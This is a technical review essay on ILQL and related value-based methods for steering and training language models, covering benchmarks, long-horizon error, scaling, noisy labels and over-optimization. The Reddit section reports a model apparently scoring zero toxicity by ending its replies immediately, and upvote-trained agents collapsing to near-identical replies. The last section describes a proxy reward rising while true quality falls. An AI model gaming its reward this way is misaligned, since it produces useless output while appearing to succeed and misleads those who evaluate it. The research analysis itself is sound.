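Another possible explanation is how the endgames were generated. The program playing the model's side made random moves at a fixed rate, whatever the position. Stronger positions therefore still led to better results on average, so averages ranked the moves well enough. Averages are misleading when good openings are especially likely to be followed by bad play, as in the artificial Wordle data. Without such a pattern, repeated updates have little to correct and can still add errors.

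The settings may also have favored Monte Carlo values. In all three dialogue tasks, the steering strength $\beta$ was 16 for Monte Carlo values and 4 for ILQL. On the yes/no reward in Visual Dialogue, raising $\beta$ from 4 to 16 improved ILQL's score from −6.65 to −5.69 at $\tau = 0.7$. Equal settings would not have been perfectly fair either, because exact Q-values under an expectile can be more spread out than averages. A test at several strengths would have been more informative.

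PPO scored below ILQL in six of the ten rows, despite training against the simulators. In the maze, its performance rose for a while and then collapsed, and Abdulhai and colleagues don't know why. They tuned the KL penalty and sometimes added an imitation loss to keep training stable. They also limited PPO to fewer than 100,000 samples, so it could probably score higher.

In the endgames, by contrast, PPO won 88% of the time. To test whether it had only collected better data, the researchers fine-tuned a model to imitate PPO's games. This model won 39% of the time, or 41% when trained only on the last ten rounds. Most of PPO's advantage therefore came from how it learned from those games.

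### Why one step can be enough

For a single response, the one-step approach has a mathematical justification. It starts from the best policy in the derivation of DPO, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each complete response by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the KL penalty. To find the best probability for the next token $a$ after a history $h$, add up these products over every response that continues $h$ with $a$, and divide by the total for every response that continues $h$. Each total is an average over the ways in which the reference model might finish the text:

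$$\pi^{\star}(a \mid h) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\lambda} \mid h, a\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\lambda} \mid h\big]}.$$

Now define

$$V^{\star}(h) = \lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\lambda} \mid h\big], \qquad Q^{\star}(h,a) = \lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\lambda} \mid h, a\big].$$

The best policy becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)\, e^{(Q^{\star} - V^{\star})/\lambda}$, which is ILQL's sampling rule with $\beta = 1/\lambda$ and the behavior model as the reference. But these values depend only on the rewards that the unchanged reference model's continuations would earn, and they involve no maximum, expectile or bootstrapping. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns this known result into a training method, with the penalty weight written as $\eta$.

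By the Bellman equation for these values, $e^{V^{\star}(h)/\lambda}$ is the reference model's average of $e^{V^{\star}(h')/\lambda}$ over the next context $h'$. Nested averages combine into one average, so the chain of updates reduces to a single expectation over finished responses.

Suppose the finished response earns 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$V^{\star} = \lambda \log\big(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\lambda}\big).$$

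An example from *Q♯* shows why the exponential matters. One token always leads to a reward of 0.1. The other leads to a reward of 1 in 5% of continuations and 0 in the rest, so its average is only 0.05. Its regularized value depends on the penalty:

| $\lambda$ | Value of the risky token | Value of the safe token |
|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.1 |
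| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.1 |

With a weak penalty, the policy can pick the good continuation later, so the risky token becomes the better choice. This is the same correction that repeated updates make in the film-review example, but here it doesn't require them.

Steering by plain averages favors the wrong token, and increasing $\beta$ lowers the reward further. If the reference model picks each token half the time, steering by averages with $\beta = 10$ yields a reward of 0.44. At $\beta = 100$, the steered model picks the safe token 99% of the time, and the reward falls to 0.11. Steering by the regularized values at $\lambda = 0.1$ yields 0.997. Both kinds of value can be learned from the same texts and rewards, and they differ only in whether one averages the rewards or their exponentials.

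The formula doesn't solve the problem of missing data. If only one continuation in a thousand earns the reward, the token is still worth 0.31 at $\lambda = 0.1$, but 100 sampled continuations will contain no success 90% of the time. The estimate will then be zero, and ILQL's expectile would do no better on the same sample.

### Decoding with one-step values

Three methods use one-step values on larger models than the original ILQL did. The first two steer generation with plain averages. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, freeze the base model and train a separate scorer to predict the reward a partial response would receive if the base model finished it. They try two ways of training the scorer. One uses the final reward of each response as the target for all of its partial versions, like Monte Carlo values. The other bootstraps from the scorer's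 own predictions for every possible next token, averaged using the base model's probabilities. Neither takes a maximum, so both estimate the same one-step value.

When the reward was response length, both scorers achieved more reward for a given KL divergence than PPO and online versions of DPO and IPO. Bootstrapping made the length predictions less noisy, but it made almost no difference on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. There, the bootstrapped scorer matched 63.1% of human choices and the one without bootstrapping matched 62.9%, both well below the 70.9% of an ordinary reward model.

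Steering token by token also helped little on that data. Sampling several blocks of text, keeping the one with the highest value and continuing from there helped more, but it still did not match best-of-K, which writes K complete responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. On the length task, the block method matched best-of-50 while sampling only six blocks at a time.

Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, argue that PPO struggles because its value network has to follow a policy that keeps changing. Their value network learns only from the frozen base model's responses. In tests with 7-billion-parameter Llama models and GPT-4 as the judge, their method won 60% of comparisons with PPO on summaries and 55% of comparisons with DPO on dialogue. It also roughly equaled best-of-128 with at most a sixth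 of the computation. The PPO result on dialogue is weak evidence because the researchers could not get PPO to train stably with three implementations and more than 20 settings.

Unlike Hong and colleagues' strategy network, this method needs token probabilities, but only for a few candidates. Han and colleagues could therefore steer GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API, which returned the five most likely tokens. With one worked example in the prompt, steering raised GPT-3.5's success rate at using a home-search tool from 62.8% to 84.5%.

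The two-token example shows that steering by averages, which they present as the solution to the KL-regularized problem, does not solve it in general. Zhou and colleagues replace the averages with the regularized values. Their value model predicts the distribution of final rewards, from which one can compute the regularized value for any $\lambda$ at generation time. To keep its predictions accurate on steered text, they let the steered model begin a response, have the reference model finish it, and train the value model on the result.

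A value model with 1 billion parameters steered Llama models with 8 billion on two sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage solved at the first attempt, with the KL divergence from the base model in parentheses:

| Base model and test | Unsteered | Plain averages | Regularized values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 (6.4) | 78.4 (2.7) |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 (7.4) | 85.1 (3.7) |
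| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 (15.3) | 27.1 (7.1) |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 (26.8) | 46.7 (8.7) |

The regularized values do better in every comparison, but by only 0.6 to 2.2 points. One reason is that an answer here is either right or wrong, so both kinds of value rise with the probability of success. They therefore rank tokens identically and differ only in how strongly they favor the better one. At $\lambda = 0.1$, plain averages favor a token with a 90% chance of success over one with a 50% chance by a factor of 55, while regularized values favor it by a factor of 1.8. When the chances are 2% and zero, the factor is 1.2 for plain averages and about 440 for regularized values. Regularized values strongly favor a token only when the alternative has almost no chance of success, which explains why they stay closer to the base model. An error like the one in the two-token example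 can occur only when rewards have more than two levels.

The same small value model raised the MATH score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 60.6% to 63.1%. A second round of data collection added only about one point on the validation problems, so most of the benefit came from the first round.

Han and colleagues had difficulty training a network that, like ILQL's, outputs a Q-value for every token in the vocabulary, and instead scored each candidate token separately. Zhou and colleagues got both designs to work, but scoring candidates separately was about one point better. It also takes more computation, since the value model must process every candidate.

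### Where repeated updates should pay

The closed formula assumes that the model chooses everything after the current token, which is false when another speaker replies. If a chatbot's question "Refund or exchange?" pleases one customer in ten, it is worth 0.1, but the formula would value it at 0.77 with $\lambda = 0.1$. Like an expectile over outcomes, the formula treats the customer's good mood as if the model had chosen it.

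The correct calculation alternates between a plain average of the next values over the customer's replies and an average of exponentials over the model's own words. These can't be combined into one expectation, so the values have to be worked out turn by turn, as repeated updates do, but this needs only one update per turn. If the model writes ten replies of 20 tokens each, carrying the final reward back to the start takes about ten updates, compared with 200 for ILQL. The formula could supply the values of the tokens inside each reply, leaving fewer places for errors to build up. Utterance-level ILQL already updates once per turn, but it has to generate and rank whole candidate replies.

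Even in conversations, repeated updates can beat averages only if later choices in the data make it hard to see how good the earlier ones were. This happens when good openings are usually followed by poor choices, or when the parts of a good strategy appear only in separate examples, as with Levine's two support workers. The maze and the house were designed this way, and the conservative reward in Visual Dialogue may have a similar structure. Twenty Questions and Guess My City apparently don't, although both last many turns.

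A one-step value is the better choice for a single summary, answer or mathematical solution, with exponentials if the rewards are graded and the penalty is weak. A developer who already has ILQL running can check whether a task needs more than that by training a second value model at $\tau = 0.5$ and testing both models over the same range of steering strengths. On the human Wordle games, this check would have favored $\tau = 0.8$ and ruled out 0.9.

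## Does it hold up on long texts and large models?

ILQL's best results come from short outputs, such as a five-letter guess in Wordle, a question about a picture, or a move in a maze. Chatbots and agents now often write thousands of tokens before their output is scored. Long outputs are hard for ILQL because the final score reaches the early tokens' value estimates through a series of Bellman updates, one per token. Large models are a separate concern because value networks, unlike language models, have often failed to improve as they grow.

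### How errors build up over tokens

Each link in this chain can add an error. Suppose that success earns 1, failure earns 0, and every link adds an error of 0.002 in the same direction. At a distance of $n$ tokens from the end, the errors add up to

$$0.002 \times \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma},$$

or simply $0.002\,n$ when $\gamma = 1$.

| Tokens from the end | Error at $\gamma = 1$ | Error at $\gamma = 0.99$ | What a reward of 1 is worth at $\gamma = 0.99$ |
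|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.007 |

Without discounting, the error 500 tokens before the end is as large as the reward. With ILQL's usual discount of 0.99, the error never exceeds 0.2, but almost none of the reward remains at that distance.

Real errors partly cancel. If their signs were random, the total error would grow with the square root of the number of tokens and reach only about 0.045 after 500. An error shared by every candidate token in a context doesn't affect steering, which depends only on the differences between Q-values. But the expectile biases the estimates upward, and using the smaller of two Q-values only partly offsets this.

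Discounting would weaken ILQL on long texts even if every value were exact. When one token decides between success and failure, steering with $\beta = 4$ multiplies the odds of the right choice by 55 if the reward comes immediately, but by only 1.03 if it comes 500 tokens later. Raising $\beta$ to about 600 would restore the effect, but an error of 0.01 in a Q-value near the end of the text would then change the odds by a factor of 400. Setting $\gamma = 1$, as RLHF usually does, avoids this problem but removes the limit on accumulated error.

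Learning over long chains is also slow, because when values are stored in a table, a reward moves back only one token per update. Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *ShiQ*, expect neural networks to behave similarly. ILQL's target network adds more delay. At AgileRL's default rate, it lags about 200 updates behind the current network, so in a table the reward would need about 100,000 updates to move back 500 tokens. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, found that ILQL took more than ten days to converge on one of their tasks, while filtered fine-tuning took less than a day.

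### A billion steps of robot data

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether more data and computation would solve the problem of long chains, as they should if long chains were only slow. They used four simulated robot tasks. In one, a robot arm had to move eight cubes into place. In two others, it had to solve versions of a puzzle in which pressing a button also flips its neighbors. In the fourth, a humanoid had to walk through a giant maze. Scripts that moved the robots toward random goals generated datasets of 1 million to 1 billion steps, while offline RL studies normally use about 1 million.

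They also made the problem easier than it would be in practice. The networks received exact positions instead of camera images, and the tests left out goals that might require generalizing beyond the data. Yet none of the four standard methods, including IQL, solved all four tasks with a billion steps, and all failed completely on the cubes. Success rates often stopped rising well short of 100% as the data grew. Poor data probably doesn't explain these failures, because the same methods could solve versions with fewer objects using data from the same scripts.

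Larger networks helped on some tasks but didn't solve the problem. When the researchers enlarged the network up to 35-fold, to 591 million parameters, performance often leveled off or fell. They tested a different offline algorithm, SAC+BC, so the results don't directly show how IQL responds to network size.

To isolate the effect of length, Park and colleagues built a simulated combination lock with 256 to 4,096 positions in a row. At each position, one of two buttons moves the player forward and the other sends the player back to the start. They compared two versions of a Q-learning algorithm, one that bootstrapped from the next position and one that bootstrapped from the position 64 steps later. Both versions had to learn the same correct answer from data that covered every position evenly.

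As the lock grew longer, the version that looked one step ahead got worse faster. Its values were much further from the truth than the other version's, and its errors grew with the distance from the end. The training loss alone would not have shown this, because both versions matched their own training targets about equally well. A larger network, a lower learning rate or a slower target network helped little or not at all.

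Shortening the chain did help on the robot tasks. Adding up the actual rewards over several steps before bootstrapping improved results substantially without enlarging the network. SHARSA, a new method that splits each task into subgoals, was the only approach with meaningful success on all four tasks, though it did not master all of them. It imitates the data to propose subgoals several steps ahead, picks the one with the highest value, and imitates the data again to reach it. Its values describe the behavior in the data, so SHARSA combines a one-step value method with a shorter chain.

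### From robots to text

In the essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Park uses these results to argue more broadly that current Q-learning does not readily extend to problems with more than about 100 "semantic decision steps", a number he offers as a rough guess. A semantic decision step is presumably a meaningful choice, and a 500-token answer may contain only a few dozen of those. But ILQL bootstraps at every token, including those that merely finish a word, and each bootstrapping step can add an error. It may therefore struggle with texts that contain far fewer than 100 real decisions.

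Text has some advantages over robot control. A pretrained model can already predict how a sentence or an argument is likely to continue, while the robot networks were trained from scratch. The lock's answers were arbitrary, so the network had to memorize them, whereas a reader can often tell halfway through an essay whether it is going well. But the robot data covered its tasks far better than any preference dataset covers language. The lock experiment is worrying for ILQL because errors accumulated even though the data had no gaps.

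Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, found that the method for turning values into a policy often affects offline RL results more than the method for learning the values. Weighted imitation, which IQL uses to train its actor, failed to make full use of the values. ILQL skips this step and uses its values to steer generation, so it might be less affected than IQL was.

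### Values as probabilities

The attempts to repair Q-learning for language models address different parts of the problem. *Q-SFT* deals with model size by storing the values in a pretrained model's token probabilities instead of new value heads. For each token $a$ in the data, Hong and colleagues compute

$$w(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \frac{p(a' \mid s')}{\pi_\beta(a' \mid s')}$$

and train the model to predict $a$ with weight $w$, spreading the remaining $1-w$ evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. The learned probability $p(a \mid s)$ then settles near $w(s,a)\,\pi_\beta(a \mid s)$, and dividing by the behavior model's probability recovers the value.

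In the shoe example, "gladly" follows "Yes" 20% of the time and gets a reward of 1, so its learned probability is 0.2. Dividing by 0.2 gives a value of 1, which becomes the weight for "Yes". The weight for "No" is 0.4. These are the best achievable values, and the method finds them without an expectile.

Dividing by the behavior model's probability can also wrongly favor very unlikely tokens. The other 80% of the answers that begin with "Yes" receive no reward, so their weight is spread evenly over the vocabulary, which gives every unseen token a probability of about 0.000016. If the behavior model assigns one of those tokens a probability of one in a million, the ratio is 16 and taking the maximum selects that token. A working implementation presumably has to cap the ratio or ignore very unlikely tokens.

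*Q-SFT* offers the most direct comparison with ILQL:

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | ILQL | Q-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Wordle | −3.81 | −2.08 | −2.11 |
| Twenty Questions | −17.3 | −14.2 | −13.1 |
| Household tasks, average success | 14% | 10% | 22% |

The three games used a 345-million-parameter GPT-2. The household tasks come from ALFWorld, a simulated home where the model has to find and move objects, and used LLaVA-1.6, a model for images and text whose smallest version has 7 billion parameters. ILQL did worse there than plain imitation. (The average counts the six types of household task equally.)

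*Q-SFT* and ILQL tied on Wordle, but *Q-SFT* won at chess. Both networks started from random weights, so only the Wordle tie fits the idea that *Q-SFT* gains by preserving pretraining. A better test used Twenty Questions with only a tenth of the data. *Q-SFT*'s lead over ILQL grew as the model was scaled up to about 1.5 billion parameters, so it seems to make better use of a larger pretrained model. It still bootstraps token by token, so it does not shorten the bootstrapping chain.

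### Predicting a range instead of a number

In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) change only the loss. They divide the possible values into bins and train the network to predict a probability for each bin, as a language model does for words. The target is a narrow bell curve centered on the number that would normally be the regression target. With their standard settings, a number in the middle of a bin gives that bin about 50% of the probability, its neighbors 23% each and the next two 2% each. The predicted value is the average of the bin values, weighted by their probabilities.

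They tested the new loss on the Wordle data from the ILQL paper, with a 125-million-parameter transformer. Given a partly played game, the network had to guess the word on its next try. The new loss raised its success rate by about 40% relative to squared error. Both versions took an ordinary maximum over the next values and used a CQL-style penalty, so the experiment tested a method similar to ILQL rather than ILQL itself.

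In Atari games, larger networks often stopped improving performance or made it worse with squared error, while performance with the new loss kept improving. The new loss also handled noisy rewards better, which would be useful for human labels. But it had no clear advantage when the games' responses to each action were fully predictable, as the next context is when a model writes a single response. The largest network had 270 million parameters and learned from a chess engine's evaluations, without bootstrapping. The results are therefore encouraging for large value networks but provide little evidence about long chains in large language models.

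ILQL could adopt this loss and still keep its expectile. If training multiplies the loss by $\tau$ for targets above the current average and by $1-\tau$ for those below, the prediction settles at the same expectile. Farebrother and colleagues did not try this combination.

### One value per turn

*ArCHer* shortens the chain by assigning values to whole turns. Its critic bootstraps from one turn to the next, as in utterance-level ILQL. But *ArCHer* trains the language model to write replies that the critic scores highly, instead of only ranking a fixed model's replies.

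Zhou and colleagues prove an upper bound on the squared error in the critic's advantage estimates. For a critic that works token by token, the bound is larger by a factor of $\gamma\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in a turn. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $L = 64$, that factor is 7.6. These are worst-case bounds, so the difference in a real system may be much smaller.

Most of the experiments trained online, but one set used fixed data from Twenty Questions:

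| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | −16.8 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | −15.4 |
| One-step values, weighted imitation | −14.5 |
| IQL values, weighted imitation | −14.1 |
| IQL values, policy gradient | −20.0 |

IQL's repeated updates again improve little on one-step values. The version in the last row got the worst possible score. Nothing kept its language model close to the data, so the model could learn to write replies that the critic scored too highly. Adding an imitation loss raised the score to −15.3.

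The table does not include ILQL, and the experiments used small models of about 100 million parameters. *ArCHer* also worked when a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote the replies, but only with online training and in a version of the game with ten possible words.

### Learning from the final reward at every token

Other methods remove the chain within a response. They use the soft values from the token-level account of DPO, in which the best policy satisfies

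$$V^{\star}(s_t) = R - \lambda \sum_{i \ge t} \log \frac{\pi^{\star}(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i \mid s_i)}.$$

Here $R$ is the reward at the end and $\lambda$ is the weight of the KL penalty. The equation holds for every possible continuation, whoever wrote it. In the shoe example with $\lambda = 0.2$, "Yes gladly" gives $1 - 0.41$, "Yes whatever" gives $0 + 0.59$ and "No sorry" gives $0.4 + 0.19$, all of which equal $0.59$. A method can therefore train on stored text by adjusting the policy and the values until the two sides are equal. The final reward reaches every token in the first update. The target contains no estimate of a later value, but it does contain the policy's own probabilities, which change during training, so the target is not perfectly stable. In a conversation, the equation holds only on average over the other speaker's replies.

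OREO, a method from Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, trains a separate value network alongside the language model in this way. DQO, from Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*, is similar, but it gives more weight to stored responses that the current policy is likely to write. Both studies trained on solutions to mathematics problems, labeled as correct or incorrect. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model solved:

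| Method and model | Test | Filtered fine-tuning | DPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OREO, Qwen 1.5B | GSM8K | 74.9 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| OREO, Qwen 1.5B | MATH | 50.3 | 49.2 | 52.5 |
| OREO, DeepSeekMath 7B | GSM8K | 83.6 | 82.4 | 85.9 |
| OREO, DeepSeekMath 7B | MATH | 47.2 | 47.2 | 49.2 |
| DQO, Qwen 7B | GSM8K | 82.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| DQO, Qwen 7B | MATH | 71.4 | 68.2 | 74.2 |
| DQO, Qwen 7B | AIME 2024 | 23.1 | 17.4 | 25.3 |

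The new methods beat filtered fine-tuning by 1 to 3 points. OREO had a larger lead on unfamiliar household tasks in ALFWorld, where a 2-billion-parameter model trained with it succeeded 79.1% of the time, compared with 68.7% for filtered fine-tuning. Neither study included ILQL.

DQO also provides a rare test of bootstrapping on text. One setting controls how far each training target looks ahead before relying on an estimated value, and DQO worked best when targets looked ahead to the end of the text. When Ji and colleagues shortened the average look-ahead to 20 tokens, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model's score fell from 64.5% to 60.2% on GSM8K and from 24.9% to 22.6% on MATH. ILQL looks only one token ahead. It also uses a different loss function, so its scores might not fall as much, but the DQO result agrees with the robot experiments.

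A separate value network still seems useful. In one incorrect solution, OREO's estimate of success fell from 0.82 to 0.39 at a wrong step, while the values implied by the policy's own probabilities barely changed. Wang and colleagues also used the value network to choose among possible next steps, which improved accuracy on 500 MATH problems by up to 17.9% in relative terms.

*ShiQ* treats the language model's logits as Q-values and calculates V from them, so it needs no value network. It first subtracts the reference model's own value so that a reward of zero leaves the model unchanged. Unlike in ILQL, the preferences cannot be separated from the trained model's weights, because the model generates text without a second network to steer it.

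Clavier and colleagues tested *ShiQ* on a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, ShiQ reached higher rewards than DPO and similar rewards to a method that needs pairs of responses. On tasks that required several rounds of calls to software tools, it beat both, probably because it could use a separate reward for each round. The researchers did not compare ShiQ with ILQL.

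### Critics for long agent tasks

More recent work suggests that distant rewards are a problem for online critics too. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) examined critics trained with PPO on ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online store. To find out which actions were better, they tried several next actions from the same point in an unfinished task and completed the task several times after each. The critics ranked actions less accurately the more steps remained, and far from the end they did little better than chance.

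Their remedy, SCALE, adds a second output that predicts whether the task will succeed. This output learns from the final outcome, without bootstrapping. An action gets credit if it and the steps after it raise the predicted chance of success, and the credit counts for less when the predictions have been unreliable. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, SCALE succeeded on 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 80.4% for PPO, and on 83.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 68.7%.

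SCALE needed to look several steps ahead. On a test of tool use with an 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 51.75. When it credited each action only with the immediate change in predicted success, it scored 39.75, which was worse than the 46.25 it scored with no action-level credit from predicted success. ILQL's advantages are also immediate changes in value, but the comparison is loose because ILQL computes them over tokens rather than whole actions and SCALE trains online.

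### The largest models and longest tasks

ILQL's record at large sizes and its record on long tasks come from different experiments:

| Method | Largest language model | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| ILQL | 20B (trlX) | about 20 short turns |
| Q-SFT | LLaVA-1.6 | 30 household steps |
| ArCHer, offline | GPT-2 | 20 short turns |
| OREO | 7B | 40 household steps |
| DQO | 7B | 4,096 tokens |
| ShiQ | 7B | several rounds of tool calls |

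The 20-billion-parameter ILQL models wrote only short summaries and single replies. ILQL's clearest natural-language success on longer tasks is Twenty Questions, with models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters. The lengths in the table are mostly limits, so many attempts ended sooner. DQO handled the longest texts, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response, but it did so by dropping the token-by-token bootstrapping that defines ILQL. No experiment here shows ILQL itself working on a response of thousands of tokens.

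None of these studies reports a commercial model trained with ILQL or a close relative. Researchers at ByteDance helped develop DQO, and *ShiQ* came mainly from Cohere, but both papers present experiments, not the training method of a product. In the essay, Park asks readers to report any real-world success of Q-learning as large as what online methods have achieved with language models. Companies rarely publish their full training methods, so some may use learned values of this kind without saying so.

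## Does it withstand noisy labels, corrupted data and over-optimized rewards?

People disagree about what deserves a reward, so preference labels contain random errors. Even accurate labels may leave out part of what matters, and a model optimized too hard for them gets worse while its score rises. Faulty collection or tampering may also make some of the data systematically wrong. ILQL did well in one experiment with random errors, but there is little evidence on over-optimization, and nobody appears to have tested ILQL on tampered data.

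### Random errors in labels

Snell and colleagues tested ILQL on 4 million Reddit comments. The model read a post or comment and wrote a reply. For the toxicity reward, an automatic filter from OpenAI gave toxic comments −10, moderately toxic ones −5 and all others 0. In a noisier version, the researchers relabeled each moderately toxic comment as harmless or fully toxic with equal probability. The average reward for these comments was still −5, but each individual reward was off by 5.

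They also had 41 people judge samples of the replies. The last column shows how many of the judgments were "toxic":

| Method | Reward | Reward with added noise | Toxic according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL, $\beta = 32$ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 of 164 |
| One-step values | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 of 159 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | −0.74 | −1.61 | 12 of 158 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | −3.51 | −3.48 | 43 of 159 |

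The noise hurt only filtered fine-tuning, because half of the moderately toxic comments now counted as harmless and entered its training data. With weaker steering, at $\beta = 4$, people judged 4 of 164 ILQL replies toxic, still a lower rate than for filtered fine-tuning.

One-step values also reached zero toxicity with both sets of labels, so repeated updating does not explain the result. Both methods average over conflicting labels and learn from the toxic comments that filtering discards.

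The task also suited steering because the ordinary model already produced many good replies for ILQL to favor. Its average of −3.51 means that at least 30% of its replies were harmless according to the filter. Srivastava and Aggarwal write that practitioners typically choose methods like ILQL for such tasks, where the goal is to suppress bad behavior within familiar data, and prefer online training for complex reasoning. ILQL would have few good replies to favor with the highly suboptimal data that Snell and colleagues warn about, such as comments that are nearly all toxic.

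Averaging also requires several labels for the same kind of reply. A Reddit thread almost never recurs word for word, so the noise cancels only if the network pools similar replies from similar threads. If it pools $n$ of the relabeled comments, the typical error in their value is $5/\sqrt{n}$, or 5 points for a single comment and 0.5 points for a hundred.

A network that memorizes individual labels gets no such benefit, and the expectile makes things worse. Suppose half of the memorized Q-values are 0 and half are −10. The average is −5, but the expectile is −4 at $\tau = 0.6$ and −1 at $\tau = 0.9$. At the higher setting, lucky labels make moderately toxic replies look almost harmless. The Reddit experiments used only $\tau = 0.6$, so they don't show how well ILQL handles noise at higher $\tau$.

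Random errors in preference pairs have a similar effect. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pairs have their labels swapped, a text that wins with probability $p$ gets an average label of

$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)(2p - 1)$$

instead of $2p - 1$. With 20% of the pairs swapped, every average shrinks to 60% of its size, but the order of the texts stays the same as long as the errors are equally common everywhere. Raising $\beta$ from 4 to 6.7 would restore the strength of the steering. With limited data, the model may instead fit some of the errors.

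DPO faces the same risk. In *TLRS-DPO* (2026), swapping 20% of the training pairs lowered DPO's performance on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark by 8.7%, while a modified version that applies penalties only to high-risk tokens lost 2.9%. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adds a penalty for overconfidence, which also made DPO more robust to noisy preferences. No one seems to have run a comparable test of ILQL with swapped pairs.

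### What the perfect scores cost

ILQL's perfect toxicity score came at the highest steering strength in the experiment, where the model had lost nearly all its variety. Entropy measures this variety. An entropy of $H$ nats corresponds to $e^H$ equally likely replies, so 2 nats is equivalent to about seven. The table also gives ROUGE-L, a version of the word-overlap score, which here compares each reply with the one a Reddit user wrote:

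| Method | Reward | Entropy (nats) | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | −3.51 | 138 | 7 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | −0.74 | 81 | 8 |
| ILQL, $\beta = 1$ | −2.15 | 290 | 7 |
| ILQL, $\beta = 4$ | −0.47 | 151 | 8 |
| ILQL, $\beta = 8$ | −0.12 | 79 | 7 |
| ILQL, $\beta = 16$ | −0.01 | 15 | 0.81 |
| ILQL, $\beta = 32$ | 0.00 | 2 | 0.35 |

The best compromise is probably $\beta = 8$. It removes 97% of the ordinary model's toxicity penalty, keeps the same overlap with human replies, and has about the same entropy as filtered fine-tuning but a much better reward. Raising $\beta$ to 32 gains only 0.12 points and eliminates almost all the variety.

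Entropy adds up over tokens, so longer replies have higher entropy. That probably explains why ILQL at $\beta = 1$ has twice the entropy of the ordinary model, and some of the later fall may come from shorter replies. ROUGE-L is also a crude measure for open conversation, where two good replies may share few words.

With one-step values at $\beta = 32$, the model got a perfect score in a more extreme way. Its entropy was 0.03 nats, and every measure of similarity to human replies was exactly zero. That includes BERTScore, which compares meanings and stayed near 0.8 for most of the other models, even those that shared almost no words with the human replies. The most likely explanation is that the model ended its reply immediately, since an empty reply is never toxic.

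The upvote reward shows a worse trade. Here Snell and colleagues trained on whether real comments had received positive votes, worth 10 points, or not, worth 0. Nobody can vote on newly generated replies under the original conditions, so a separate model trained on other comments from the same source predicted the votes. (Human raters could not judge this reliably without the thread and its community.)

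| $\beta$ | ILQL score | ILQL entropy | One-step score | One-step entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.29 | 39 | 6.23 | 34 |
| 8 | 9.05 | 1.6 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 32 | 9.83 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

Filtered fine-tuning scored 7.06 with an entropy of 101 nats, beating ILQL at $\beta = 1$ on both measures. ILQL scored higher at $\beta = 4$, with 7.47, but its entropy had fallen to only 8 nats. A model with an entropy of 0.18 nats and only two possible replies to a prompt would choose one of them more than 95% of the time.

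ILQL agents trained for upvotes received a score of exactly −5.00 from the toxicity filter, with no variation across the evaluation, while the ordinary model averaged −3.51. The filter apparently rated every reply as moderately toxic. The agents may have been giving nearly the same reply to every prompt, and the upvote reward included no penalty for toxicity.

Snell and colleagues also advise against offline RL where outputs must satisfy a constraint on their overall distribution, such as fairness. A reward for each reply can't easily express such a constraint. If a hiring assistant must recommend two equally qualified groups equally often, no single recommendation breaks the rule. Strong steering can then turn a trivial difference in Q-values into a large bias. If two otherwise equally common recommendations differ by 0.1, the higher-valued one's share is 60% at $\beta = 4$ and 96% at $\beta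 = 32$.

### Measured over-optimization

Measuring over-optimization requires both the reward being optimized, called the proxy, and a better measure of quality, often called the gold reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead of human judges to provide the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and tracked both the proxy and gold rewards.

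The gold reward first rose and then fell while the proxy kept rising. For PPO, the gold reward followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the starting model and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and its data. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold reward peaks at some distance $d^\star$ and returns to its starting level at $e\,d^\star$. In terms of KL divergence, a model that drifts 7.4 times past the best point has lost everything it gained.

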